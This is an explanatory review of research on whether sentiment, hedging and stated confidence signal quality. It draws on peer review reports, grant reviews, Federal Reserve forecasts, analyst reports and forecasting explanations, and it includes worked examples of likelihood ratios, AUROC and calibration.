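# Sentiment, Hedging and Stated Confidence as Signs of the Quality of a Text

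## What the signals are and how their worth is measured

Surface signals are features of a text's wording, such as its tone or words like "might", that a reader or a program can identify without checking whether the text is right. People rely on them because they often cannot check the text itself. A journal editor rarely has time to redo the analysis that a peer reviewer criticises, an investor cannot know next year's earnings, and most people who ask a chatbot a question do not know the answer. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, now write some of the text that needs judging. Developers also use them to score such text, and a model used this way is called an LLM judge. Research on surface signals deals mostly with how positive a text sounds, how much it hedges and how sure its author claims to be.

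### One piece of advice in six versions

Suppose a heating engineer writes to a customer. The first row below gives her advice in plain words. Each later row changes one signal and keeps the facts as close to the original as the wording allows.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Plain | The boiler's heat exchanger has a crack. A repair costs £900 and lasts two winters. Replace the boiler this autumn. |
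| More positive sentiment | Happily, I found the fault: the boiler's heat exchanger has a crack. A repair costs £900 and buys two cosy winters. Treat yourself to a new boiler this autumn. |
| Hedged | The boiler's heat exchanger probably has a crack. A repair might cost around £900 and last perhaps two winters. I think you should replace the boiler this autumn. |
| Boosted | The boiler's heat exchanger definitely has a crack. A repair certainly costs £900 and clearly lasts two winters. You must replace the boiler this autumn. |
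| Less assertive, no hedge | The boiler's heat exchanger has a crack. A repair costs £900 and lasts two winters. Have you thought about a new boiler for this autumn? |
| With stated confidence | The boiler's heat exchanger has a crack. A repair costs £900 and lasts two winters. Replace the boiler this autumn. I am 80% sure of this advice. |

Sentiment is how positive or negative the wording is. Words such as "happily" and "cosy" make it more positive without changing the facts described. Tone is broader and also includes warmth and enthusiasm. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "probably", "might" or "I think", and a booster, such as "definitely", strengthens one. Both are epistemic markers, though some papers use the terms "weakeners" and "strengtheners" instead.

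Writers also hedge for reasons that have little to do with doubt. In *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives*, Paige, Soubki and colleagues (2024) review older linguistic work that separates hedges that make a description less exact ("sort of") from those that hold back the speaker's commitment ("I think") or pass responsibility to somebody else ("according to her estimates"). They also cite a study of peer tutoring in which confident tutors hedged to spare their partners embarrassment. The engineer's "I think you should" may only be politeness. Researchers also disagree about which phrases count as hedges. *You should probably read this* (2024), a paper on finding hedges by computer, lists "clearly" as a hedge phrase, although it is a booster by the definition above.

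Assertiveness is how sure a text sounds to its reader, regardless of what its author knows. Hedges and boosters contribute to it but do not fully determine it. For example, the fifth version contains no hedge but still sounds less sure than the first, because a question has replaced an instruction. Stated confidence is the author's explicit report of how sure she is, in words or as a number.

An answer can sound more or less assertive than the confidence stated for it. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 classify political statements as true or false, explain each verdict and score its own uncertainty. They then measured how assertive the explanations sounded. The two measures correlated at only 0.3, where 1 would mean that they ranked the answers identically and 0 that they were unrelated. Ghafouri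 and colleagues call the score "internal certainty", but the model wrote it on request and they then adjusted it using separate data, so "stated confidence" seems a better name.

### Word lists, classifiers and prompts

The simplest way to measure a signal is with a word list. A program counts the words in a text that appear on the list and divides by the text's length. One of the most widely used programs is LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), which the psychologist James Pennebaker and colleagues first built to analyse essays by people who had lived through trauma. It sorts words into psychological categories and reports the percentage in each. It also gives a few summary scores, such as "emotional tone", whose exact formulas are not public. Researchers do not always check that LIWC works on their material. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Analyses in Software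 Engineering Text*, found 43 software engineering papers that used LIWC, and 26 of them contained no formal evaluation of it.

Simply counting words ignores context, which causes the method's typical errors. If "may" is on a list of hedges, a program that ignores capital letters will count the month in "the inspection is on 4 May" as a hedge. A more serious error is to confuse a text's subject with its mood. An article about a successful cancer treatment can be scored as negative because it is full of words like "cancer" and "pain".

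Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, tested a general-purpose list of negative words from the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary on 50,115 annual reports that US companies filed between 1994 and 2008. They found that 73.8% of the list's hits were words without a negative meaning in a financial report, such as "tax", "cost" and "vice" (as in vice-president). In one mining company's report for 1999, the word "mine" made up over a quarter of the negative count. Errors on words that every company uses, such as "tax", mostly add noise to a result, but errors on "mine" are concentrated in one industry, so a researcher may mistake a difference between industries for a difference in tone. Loughran and McDonald (2015) later judged that about 83% of the words that Diction, another common program, counted as "optimistic" in company reports were likely misclassified.

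Their own remedy was a list of 2,337 negative words chosen for finance, with further lists for uncertainty, weak modal words ("could") and strong modal words ("must"). The lists are an improvement, but they have limits. Companies often put bad news in positive words ("did not benefit"), and the only safeguard was to check for six negating words, such as "not" and "never", among the three words before a positive one. Word lists also become outdated. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* reports that the words on the negative list became less negative over time in annual reports.

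A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, so it can take the surrounding words into account. The one in *You should probably read this* also uses each word's part of speech, which helps distinguish the verb "may" from the month. Paige and colleagues trained BERT, a small, older language model, on transcripts of people retelling a Roadrunner cartoon from memory, in which one team member had marked every hedge by hand. It reached an F1 score of 0.91. F1 combines the share of flagged words that really are hedges with the share of all hedges that the program flags, and 1 is perfect. A typical error was flagging "like" in comparisons such as "it's like an open elevator". The team checked 100 of BERT's apparent errors and found that 34 were mistakes in the hand-marking, so its true performance was somewhat better than the score.

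Classifiers can do much worse on kinds of text they were not trained on. *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (2012) describes a classifier that did better on scientific texts than on news articles, but its results on 153 hand-labelled sentences were too unreliable for firm conclusions about either kind of text.

A researcher can prompt a language model instead of training one, for example by instructing it to list every hedge in a sentence. OpenAI's GPT-4o, given three worked examples in its prompt, reached an F1 of only 0.71 on the cartoon transcripts, mainly because it flagged too much. Of the 66 false alarms that Paige and colleagues examined, 37 were fillers such as "uh". This is partly a matter of definition, since the team had decided beforehand not to count fillers, which speakers do not fully control. But such errors are to be expected with prompting, because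 the model can apply a broader or narrower definition than the researcher intends. Models newer than GPT-4o may well score higher, but a better model does not by itself settle which definition the researcher wants.

Language models are better suited to measuring assertiveness than word lists, which cannot capture a reader's impression. Ghafouri and colleagues collected human ratings of 800 texts and trained GPT-4o further on part of them, which cut the error of earlier tools by more than half. They then asked 467 Americans to rate explanations that GPT had written in more and less assertive versions. The model's scores correlated with these ratings at a little under 0.6, partly because the model can distinguish the more assertive versions from the less assertive ones. Among the less assertive explanations alone, the correlation was about 0.05, so the model probably cannot rank less assertive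 texts.

### Informativeness and influence

Measuring hedging accurately does not show what hedging is worth as a signal. A signal's informativeness is how well it separates good texts from bad ones. Its influence is how much it changes an evaluator's judgement when the content stays the same. If the engineer's hedges had no connection with whether her diagnoses were right, but customers still called in a second engineer each time she hedged, her hedges would have influence but no informativeness.

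To measure informativeness, a researcher compares the signal in unaltered texts with a quality criterion, such as whether an answer was correct, how far a forecast missed or whether a finding replicated. Paige and colleagues cite an early case from 1993, in which people trying to recall the answers to trivia questions voiced more doubt when they felt less sure of knowing them. A later multiple-choice test on the same questions confirmed that the feeling was accurate. The criterion has to be independent of the signal. If the criterion is another reader's opinion of the text, and hedging lowers that opinion, hedges will appear to predict poor quality even where the two are unrelated.

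Measuring a signal's influence requires an experiment. The researcher prepares versions of one text that differ only in the signal, shows them to evaluators and compares the verdicts. In *From Delays to Densities*, Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024) prepared two such versions of a weather forecast. One gave tonight's most likely low temperature as a plain number, and the other put "might be around" before the same number and added further hedges.

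Such designs can confuse the effect of style with that of content, because a hedge can change the claim itself. "The repair lasts two winters" and "the repair might last two winters" are different claims, so a customer who relies less on the second may be responding to its content. The weather forecast largely avoids this problem because both versions gave the same range of temperatures and the same interval with a 50% chance, so the hedges added little to the uncertainty already expressed in numbers. Evaluators tend to trust assertive text more, but not always. Stokes and colleagues mention earlier work in which readers found descriptions of medical research more trustworthy when they were hedged.

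Measuring quality also requires specifying what is being judged. Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals*, point out that credibility always belongs to a target, which may be a piece of content or the source that spreads it. Texts that assess something have another target, the thing they assess. If a paper has a fatal error, a harsh review of it can be excellent, while a kind review that misses the error is poor. The negative words are evidence about the paper rather than the review. A researcher who wants to know whether sentiment tracks the quality of reviews therefore needs a criterion for the review itself, such as whether its objections are valid, rather than whether the journal accepted the paper.

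### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers to factual questions, 300 are wrong. Hedges appear in 40% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones.

| | Hedged | Not hedged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Right | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Of the 260 hedged answers, 120 (46%) are wrong, compared with 180 of the 740 unhedged answers (24%). Hedging is clearly informative, but it is a poor filter. Discarding every hedged answer would remove 140 right answers along with 120 wrong ones, and it would miss 180 of the 300 errors.

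The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence. It is the share of wrong answers that show the signal divided by the share of right answers that show it, here 0.40 / 0.20 = 2. Multiplying the odds of an error before anyone looks at the wording by this ratio gives the odds once the signal is seen. The initial odds are 300 to 700, or 0.43. A hedge doubles them to 0.86, a probability of 0.86 / 1.86, or 46%. The absence of a hedge has a ratio of 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75, which lowers the odds to 0.32 and the probability to 24%. The ratio also shows how far a signal should move a reader's estimate. The evidence warrants a move from 30% to 46% on seeing a hedge, so a reader who jumps to 80% has overreacted, though in the right direction.

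The starting odds depend on the base rate, the share of all answers that are wrong. If only 5% were wrong and the author hedged as before, a hedged answer would be wrong about 10% of the time. If 60% were wrong, a hedged answer would be wrong 75% of the time, and even an unhedged answer would be wrong more than half the time. A finding that hedged answers are wrong 46% of the time therefore does not apply to an easier or harder set of questions. The likelihood ratio still applies, but only if the author hedges right and wrong answers at the same rates on both sets, which a researcher would have to check.

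Stated confidence usually takes many values, so a single ratio no longer sums it up. The common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the signal ranks a randomly drawn wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly drawn right one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the measure does not depend on the base rate. In the example, the wrong answer has a hedge and the right one has none in 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32 of such pairs. Both or neither have one in 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.56 of pairs, and half of that is 0.28, so the AUROC is 0.32 + 0.28 = 0.60.

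The AUROC depends only on the order of the answers. Calibration measures whether the stated confidence matches the share of right answers, so claims made at 70% should be right 70% of the time. If the author had written "54% sure" on each hedged answer and "76% sure" on the rest, the author would be well calibrated, because those are the true shares of right answers in the two groups. With "90% sure" and "99% sure" instead, the order and the AUROC of 0.60 would not change, but the calibration would be terrible, because both numbers are far too high. An author who wrote "70% sure" on all 1,000 answers would be perfectly calibrated overall, but the AUROC would be 0.5 and a reader could not use the stated confidence to choose which answers to check.

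Similarly, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model's stated confidence, when it spreads over more values, can help rank answers even if it is not calibrated. Prompts that cued an attitude of certainty raised the stated confidence but did not bring it closer to the confidence computed from the model's output probabilities. An evaluator can still use such scores to decide which answers to check first, but not how far to trust any one answer.

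## Tone, hedging and stated confidence in peer review reports

Before a journal publishes a research article, its editor usually sends the manuscript to a few other researchers for peer review. These reviewers report on its strengths and faults and often recommend a decision, but the editor makes it. Funding agencies and computer science conferences use much the same procedure. The wording of a report might indicate what the reviewer recommends, how good the manuscript is or how good the report itself is. Most research has compared wording with the recommendation, which is the easiest of the three to record.

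### Tone and the reviewer's recommendation

*Large-scale language analysis of peer review reports* (Buljan, Garcia-Costa and colleagues, 2020) examined 472,449 reports from 61 Elsevier journals. Reviewers recommended acceptance in 5.6% of them, minor revisions in 28.5%, major revisions in 34.2% and rejection in 31.7%. The team also knew each journal's field and whether it used double-blind review, in which reviewers do not know who wrote the manuscript. They inferred the reviewers' gender, mostly from first names.

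They measured sentiment with the emotional tone score of LIWC, a word-counting program; with SentimentR, which uses a different vocabulary; and with Stanford CoreNLP, which relies on machine learning. In all three, reports recommending acceptance were the most positive, followed by those recommending minor revisions, major revisions and rejection. This agreement is reassuring because a word list can misread phrases such as "low risk of bias", which is praise in a medical review. Such errors evidently do not hide the pattern across hundreds of thousands of reports, but they could still make a single report's score misleading.

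The reviewer's recommendation affected the report's language more than anything else the team examined. Women wrote somewhat more positive reports than men, and reports for social science and economics journals were more positive than those in other fields, but these differences were small. The team detected no association between double-blind review and sentiment.

Buljan and colleagues interpret the small effects of field, gender and type of review as a sign that peer review is robust, which seems too strong. Their results show that reviewers in different settings express their verdicts in similar ways, but reviewers who were wrong equally often in every field would produce the same pattern. The team did not examine the manuscripts and acknowledges that it could not tell how reliable the reviewers were.

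In a smaller study, *Linguistic Features in Peer Reviewer Reports*, Glonti, Hren and colleagues used LIWC to analyse 440 reports from the control group of a trial of reviewer training at The BMJ, a medical journal. Of these, 330 recommended rejection. The other 110 formed an "acceptance" group, although 42 of them asked for major revisions. The reports recommending rejection again had a more negative tone. Every report in the trial reviewed one of the same three manuscripts, so differences between manuscripts can explain less of this contrast than they could in a sample from 61 journals. The tone seems to reflect the reviewer's opinion of the manuscript, whether or not that opinion is correct.

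Reviews of grant proposals show a similar link. In *Studying grant decision-making*, van den Besselaar, Sandström and Schiffbaenker (2018) analysed the reviews of 3,030 applications to the European Research Council's 2014 competition for early-career researchers. They extended LIWC's word lists with terms common in these reviews, such as "groundbreaking" and "world class". In a summary of the work, *linguistic analysis reveals the hidden details of research grant proposal peer review*, van den Besselaar and Sandström (2018) report that the frequency of positive and negative evaluation words correlated with the applicants' final scores.

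However, positive wording did not mean that an application was likely to succeed. On average, positive evaluation words made up 4.31% of the text and negative ones 1.76%, but only 352 applications, or 12%, won a grant. Tone is therefore useful here only in comparison with other reviews. One panel wrote that "if the project would be successful, it would really change the field", but it thought the project would probably fail and gave it a low score. Criticism alone is not a reliable sign of the outcome either. *Peer review analyze*, which presents a collection of labelled reviews for computational research, reports that most review text is neutral and that negative comments are also common in reviews of accepted papers.

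The scores may be poor evidence of a proposal's quality. Van den Besselaar and colleagues calculate that the panels had less than ten minutes per proposal, and many panel members had to judge work outside their own speciality. Their analysis suggests that panels mainly looked for weak points, which may have led them to reject risky projects with large potential benefits. If so, negative wording could predict a low score very well and still be weak evidence of whether the research deserved funding.

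People also learn more from a review's wording than simple programs do. In *Analyzing sentiments in peer review reports*, Luo, Feliciani and colleagues (2022) studied reviews from two national funding agencies. They coded sentiment by hand and measured it with two word-list programs, TextBlob and VADER. Both measures correlated positively with the reviewers' scores or the proposals' rankings, but the correlation was stronger for hand-coded sentiment. Hand-coded sentiment also predicted quite accurately which proposals received funding, while the programs were only moderately accurate. The hand-coded and automatic results did not agree closely. Luo and colleagues conclude that the programs are useful only in some situations. Funding decisions are a weak test of quality, since the agencies use the reviews to make them.

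Comparing tone across fields is also risky. Müller, Okasa and colleagues (2026), in *Gender and disciplinary differences in grant proposal peer review*, used trained classifiers instead of a word list to analyse 39,280 reports that the Swiss National Science Foundation received between 2016 and 2023. Reviews in the social sciences and humanities were longer and more critical than those in the life sciences, while reviews in mathematics, the natural sciences and technology were shorter and more positive. In the Elsevier journals, however, the social science and economics reports were the most positive, so a field's usual tone seems to depend on the setting. A funder that ranked Swiss proposals from all fields by the tone of their reviews could penalise the humanities for their reviewers' habits.

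### Confidence scores at AI conferences

Some AI conferences ask reviewers to rate their confidence in their own evaluation, so researchers can compare stated confidence with hedging. *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?* (Wu, Xi and Zhang, 2025) uses about 34,000 reports on 9,992 papers. About 97% of the reports came from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference that makes its reviews public. The confidence scale runs from 1 ("an educated guess") to 5 (absolutely certain and very familiar with the relevant literature), and the average was about 3.7.

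To find hedged sentences, the team trained a classifier on 46,411 sentences from HedgePeer, an existing collection of peer reviews with the expressions of uncertainty marked. The classifier labelled 88% of 5,802 other sentences from the collection correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would have been right 74% of the time, because that share of the collection's sentences contained no marked uncertainty. As a further check, the team filtered the flagged sentences with a list of 378 hedge words, though the list also contains the booster "clearly" and the word "should", which reviewers often use to make a request.

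The table gives the averages that Wu and colleagues report. The hedged share is a simple division of their rounded figures.

| Confidence score | Words per report | Sentences per report | Hedged sentences per report | Hedged share of sentences | Negative share of sentiment in hedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | 12 | 2 | 17% | 61% |
| 2 | 354 | 18 | 3 | 17% | 64% |
| 3 | 435 | 22 | 3 | 14% | 65% |
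| 4 | 492 | 25 | 4 | 16% | 67% |
| 5 | 511 | 27 | 5 | 19% | 71% |

The share of hedged sentences barely changes with reviewers' stated confidence. The most confident reviewers wrote more hedged sentences than the least confident ones, contrary to what one would expect if hedges mainly expressed doubt, but they also wrote more than twice as much. Rounding alone could account for the differences in share, since an average of "2" hedged sentences could be anything from 1.5 to 2.5, or 13% to 21% of 12 sentences. The exact share is also uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives an average of only about 15 sentences per report. Hedged sentences per hundred words show no steady trend either, so an editor could learn very little about a reviewer's stated confidence by counting hedges.

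The correlations in the paper are small too. The team correlated the confidence score with how often the hedged sentences discussed each of seven topics, such as clarity or comparison with earlier work, rather than with the number of hedges. The strongest correlation, 0.13 for comparison with earlier work, is statistically significant in a sample this large, but it explains less than 2% of the variation in the reviewers' ranks.

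Individual hedge words may be more informative than the total. Among the ten most frequent hedge words at each confidence level, "seems" fell from 11% of uses at confidence 1 to 6% at confidence 5, while "should" rose from 6% at confidence 1 to 10% at confidence 4. Unsure reviewers may be describing their impressions while surer ones ask for changes, but the team did not test this explanation.

Wu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the scores and the wording are highly consistent. Their argument is weak because they treat opposite patterns as support for this conclusion, so it is hard to see what result would have counted against it. They count tentative words in low-confidence reports as consistent with the scores. They also count it as consistent when high-confidence reports contain more hedged sentences, arguing that experts are aware of more limitations.

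The study also found that papers with more confident reviewers were somewhat less likely to be accepted. Each additional point of confidence went with about 11% lower odds of acceptance, after adjusting for the topics in the hedged sentences. This is equivalent to a drop from a 33% chance of acceptance to about 31%. The study does not test whether confident reviewers are right, and a rejection cannot independently confirm a reviewer's judgement because reviewers influence the decision. Confident reviewers may notice more real faults, or they may just be harsher.

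A better test would use a manuscript whose faults the researcher already knows. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, describe an earlier study in which reviewers for a medical journal were sent a fictitious manuscript with known flaws. Adding a confidence score would show whether more confident reviewers find more of the flaws. The ICLR scale would still measure calibration poorly, because its levels are descriptions rather than percentages. It also combines certainty with knowledge of the literature, so a reviewer who is certain of a mathematical error but new to the topic has no obvious score.

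Sounding confident in a review may also differ from reporting high confidence. LIWC's "clout" score is high for a confident, expert style and low for a tentative one. In both the Elsevier and BMJ reports, reviewers who recommended rejection scored lower on clout than those who recommended acceptance. At the AI conferences, however, higher stated confidence was associated with rejection. The comparison is only suggestive because the reviewers and fields were different, but one plausible explanation is that reviewers who are sure of a negative verdict still phrase it gently.

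### Doubt and courtesy

Linguists describe some hedges as face-saving, meaning that they protect the dignity of the speaker or the person addressed. Reviewers have plenty of reason to use them, since they are criticising colleagues' work and may look foolish if a bold objection turns out to be mistaken. One ICLR reviewer, who had chosen the highest confidence score, wrote that a method's "time complexity seems exponential with respect to the number of hops", which means the method would become extremely slow on complicated questions. The reviewer may have written "seems" because they had not worked through the calculation, or because they were sure of the problem but wanted to leave the authors room to respond.

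Hedges in reviews tend to accompany criticism. In the ICLR-dominated sample, most of the sentiment in hedged sentences was negative, and the negative share was largest among the most confident reviewers. Müller and colleagues found that "seems", "somewhat" and "bit" were among the words that best distinguished negative sentences in Swiss grant reviews, along with "lack", "unclear" and "weakness". Some of these hedges could express real doubt, since finding a fault in unfamiliar work is difficult. But reviewers can be just as unsure about a paper's merits, so courtesy probably explains part of the pattern.

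If reviewers hedge partly out of courtesy, they should hedge more when they sign their reports. In *An AI-Assisted Analysis of Published PeerJ Open Peer Reviews*, Wang, Wolfram and Shumate compared signed and anonymous reports from PeerJ, a journal that lets reviewers choose whether to sign. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label the sentences of 11,321 first-round reports on 4,100 published manuscripts. Reviewers had signed 37.5% of the reports. Criticism made up about 25% of the signed reports and 27% of the anonymous ones, and the signed reports contained significantly more hedging.

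The difference in criticism is small, and signing may not be its cause. Reviewers who liked a manuscript may have been more willing to sign their reports, and they would have had less to criticise anyway. PeerJ does not publish reviews of rejected manuscripts, so the harshest reports are probably missing from the sample. Signed reports also hedge more even though they criticise less, which is harder to explain by a better opinion of the manuscript and is therefore better evidence of courtesy.

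Wang and colleagues' measure of hedging also captures politeness. One of their examples, "has the potential to be much better and more relevant", is a polite way of calling the manuscript weak and expresses no doubt about whether it is currently good enough. A higher score for signed reports therefore does not show that those reviewers were less sure.

Hedging can be a weaker sign that an objection is mistaken when reviewers also hedge out of courtesy. Suppose instead that anonymous reviewers hedge only when they have doubts. They raise 140 valid objections and 60 mistaken ones, and hedge 10% of the valid ones and 40% of the mistaken ones. Of the 38 hedged objections, 24 are mistaken, or 63%, so an editor would do well to check the hedged objections first.

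Now suppose the same reviewers sign their reports and, out of politeness, also hedge half of the objections they had previously stated plainly. They now hedge 77 valid and 42 mistaken objections, so only 35% of the hedged objections are mistaken, compared with 30% of all objections. The likelihood ratio has fallen from 4 to about 1.3. The reviewers know as much as before, but their hedges are now nearly useless to the editor. An editor who kept treating hedged objections as doubtful would dismiss many valid ones. The editor would avoid this problem by asking reviewers separately which objections they are sure of, provided they answer candidly.

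### What raises the rating of a review

Editors and conference organisers sometimes rate peer review reports, for instance to reward good reviewers, and researchers use such ratings to test changes to peer review. Goldberg and colleagues examined how far these ratings can be trusted at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference. They collected 24,638 ratings of 9,870 reports. The raters were authors, reviewers, the meta-reviewers who oversee reviewers, and outside researchers who had not handled the paper.

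They also ran a randomised experiment on length, another surface signal. They took ten reports and made a longer version of each without adding useful content, for example by repeating the summary or copying in the paper's abstract. The average length rose from 268 to 755 words. They randomly assigned 458 outside researchers to rate either the original or the padded version of one report. On a scale from 1 to 7, the padded reports averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73. If one rating of each version of the same report is picked at random, the padded version has a 64% chance of scoring higher, with ties counting half.

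Padding raised the score for coverage the most, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, even though the longer reports covered nothing new. It also raised the scores for understanding, supporting evidence and constructiveness. People who had served as meta-reviewers were less affected, with an overall increase of 0.39 points, compared with 0.58 among other reviewers. Length may still be informative in ordinary reports. Goldberg and colleagues cite a study in which published articles that had received longer reviews later attracted more citations.

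Their evidence on favourable verdicts comes from ordinary ratings rather than an experiment. They found 418 cases in which an author had rated two reports on the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. In each case the two reports were similar in length, and people other than the authors had rated them within one point of each other for quality. The authors rated the favourable report 1.41 points higher on average.

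This is probably mostly bias. Among the other groups, the favourability of a report was not strongly related to its rating, so favourable reports do not seem to have been much better. Authors know their own work well and may notice misunderstandings that other readers miss, which could justify some of the gap. But authors also rated the favourable reports about one point higher for coverage, which is harder to explain by misunderstandings alone.

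Ratings of reviews are therefore a doubtful measure of quality. Even without padding, when two people rated the same two reports and neither gave a tie, they disagreed about which was better roughly 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random scores. The ratings do have some value, since in the study with the fictitious manuscript, editors' ratings of the reports correlated somewhat with the number of known flaws that the reviewers had found. But the effect of length could easily mislead a researcher studying whether confident reviewers write better reports. At the AI conferences, the most confident reviewers wrote more than twice as much as the least confident, so their reports might well receive higher ratings even if they were no better.

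## Written forecasts by central bank staff, financial analysts and forecasters

The error in a forecast of 3% growth can be measured once the official figure is out, whereas ratings of peer reviews partly reflect the raters' own preferences. Many forecasters also explain their numbers in prose, so researchers can compare the wording with the error. Some researchers test whether the wording predicts the direction of the error, meaning whether the outcome will be better or worse than the forecast. Others test whether it predicts the size of the error, and therefore how far to trust the forecast.

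### Tone in Federal Reserve staff forecasts

Before each meeting of the committee that sets US interest rates, staff at the Federal Reserve Board, the US central bank, prepare a forecast of the economy. For decades this forecast was called the Greenbook. It combined figures for growth, unemployment and inflation with several thousand words of explanation, and the public could read it only after five years. In *The Power of Narrative Sentiment in Economic Forecasts*, Sharpe, Sinha and Hollrah (2019) measured the tone of Greenbooks from 1970 to 2009 and compared it with how the economy later performed.

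They call their measure "Tonality". They began with the same Harvard dictionary that worked poorly on company reports and removed words that mean something else in an economic forecast. The dictionary treats "fed" as negative, for instance, because of the phrase "fed up". This left 231 positive words, such as "abundant", and 102 negative ones, such as "sluggish". They gave each word more weight the more often it occurs in a Greenbook and the rarer it was in the previous 40. Two uses of "gloomy" may therefore outweigh several uses of "upward", which is common in these documents. Tonality is the total weight of the positive words minus that of the negative words, rescaled so that the average Greenbook scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

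The program counts "no further rise" as positive, but this had little effect on the scores. When the team left out sentiment words that followed a negation, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.98. The choice of word list mattered far more. Scores based on Loughran and McDonald's finance lists correlated with Tonality at only 0.16, and the two moved in opposite directions for years at a time, so a result for Tonality may not hold for other measures of tone.

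Tonality is generally higher when the staff forecast faster growth and lower when they forecast rising unemployment or higher inflation. It also predicts errors in the growth and unemployment forecasts to a modest degree, so the text does more than restate the numbers. When the text was more positive than usual, growth tended to be higher than forecast and unemployment lower. Tonality explained 3% of the variation in growth errors one quarter ahead and 4% four quarters ahead. A smoothed version, which removes short-lived jumps between documents, explained 12% of the variation in four-quarter growth errors and 14% for unemployment. Neither version predicted whether inflation would be higher or lower than forecast.

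Tone mainly helped predict the risk that growth would fall far short of the forecast. Sharpe and colleagues estimated how the worst and best tenths of errors in the growth forecasts shifted with tone. The worst shortfalls were larger after more pessimistic texts, but tone made no detectable difference to how far growth exceeded the forecast in the best cases.

Tone also helped most when the staff's numerical forecasts were weak predictors. When the staff forecast growth below 2.5% for the coming year, the numerical forecast alone explained almost none of the variation in actual growth, but the forecast and smoothed tone together explained 31%. When they forecast faster growth, adding smoothed tone raised the share explained from 31% to 44%. In periods of high economic uncertainty, the share rose from 20% to 58%. These figures measure fit to past data, and forecasts of weak growth probably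 cluster around a handful of recessions, so the gains may well be smaller in future.

Controlling for the staff's latest forecast revision did not change the result. This is evidence against the explanation that the staff updated their prose faster than their numbers. Forecasters who adjust too slowly tend to revise in the same direction again, so the revision should have accounted for much of what tone predicts. Tonality also predicted errors in a survey of private forecasters, so the cause is probably not specific to the staff's figures. It seems more likely that the number gives a central estimate while the text conveys the risks around it, although Tonality showed no relationship with the balance of risks that professional forecasters reported in another survey.

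The staff rarely expressed these risks as uncertainty. Many Greenbooks never use "uncertain" or "uncertainty", and the words were rare even shortly before the financial crisis of 2008–09. A reader looking only for explicit doubt would probably have missed some of the warning in the tone.

### What a number leaves out

Forecasters put useful information in their prose that they leave out of their numbers. Xiao and Zang (2025) argue in *Vague Knowledge* that they often have no good way to express this information as numbers. They distinguish precise signals, such as prices and accounts, from vague ones, such as the impression that a company has become better at innovating. In one of their examples, someone who calls a man "tall" rules out many heights without claiming to know that he is 180 cm. The word is informative, but no single number has the same meaning. An analyst who admires a new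 chief executive may likewise expect higher profits without being able to say how much higher.

In a simplified form of their model, the outcome has three parts:

outcome = expectation from precise signals + expectation from vague signals + chance

The analyst's number includes only the first part. Suppose the accounts support earnings of $5.00 per share and the vague good news adds 10 cents on average. The analyst cannot know the news is worth that much, so she forecasts $5.00, which is 10 cents too low on average. If her prose reflects the news, her forecasts should be too low when her prose is positive and too high when it is negative.

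Xiao and Zang tested this on 209,723 analyst reports about large US companies from 1995 to 2012. They used FinBERT, a classifier trained on financial text, to label each sentence as positive, negative or neutral. A report's tone was its share of positive sentences minus its share of negative ones. As the theory predicts, the earnings forecasts in more positive reports were too low. The effect was small, with an increase of one standard deviation in tone shifting the expected error by 6% of the error's standard deviation. It remained when they compared one analyst's reports on the same company over time, so it is not simply due to some analysts writing more positively than others. Analysts also tended to raise their forecasts after a positive report and cut them after a negative one.

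Tone predicted forecast errors two to almost three times as strongly in vague reports as in others. Xiao and Zang classed a report as vague if it contained more hedged sentences, or more sentences without figures, than was usual for that analyst. A reader who skips the hedged passages may therefore miss information that the numerical forecast lacks. This result concerns the direction of errors and does not show whether forecasts in hedged reports have larger or smaller errors.

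The pattern has other possible explanations. An analyst might keep her number close to her colleagues' forecasts and put her real opinion in the text. Xiao and Zang developed their paper from an earlier one subtitled "Analyst Conservative Bias", which suggests that they once favoured an explanation of this kind. Tone also predicted errors better when analysts were busy. Xiao and Zang attribute this to the effort of turning impressions into figures, but busy analysts may also just not have updated their spreadsheets yet. Under any of these explanations, investors can learn a little from the text that is not in the numerical forecast.

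### Good forecasters and good forecasts

*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) studied the size of errors instead. Its first dataset came from Good Judgment Open, a website where people estimate the probability of events such as a North Korean missile launch and can explain their reasoning. The dataset had 55,099 forecasts by 2,284 people after the researchers removed very short explanations and people with fewer than five explanations.

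They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 5% scores 0.0025 if the event does not happen and 0.9025 if it does. They standardised the scores within each question so that nobody could rank highly just by choosing easy questions. Then they compared the explanations of the 500 best and 500 worst forecasters.

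| Feature | Measure | Best 500 compared with worst 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Sentences that a classifier marks as uncertain; tentative words counted by LIWC | More |
| Readability | Two standard formulas | Harder to read |
| Emotion | Strength of sentiment, whether positive or negative | Weaker |
| Length | Average number of words and punctuation marks | 69 compared with 47 |

The emotion measure gives the same score to an enthusiastic explanation and an equally gloomy one. The result therefore suggests that good forecasters write more neutrally, but it does not show whether they are more positive or more negative than others.

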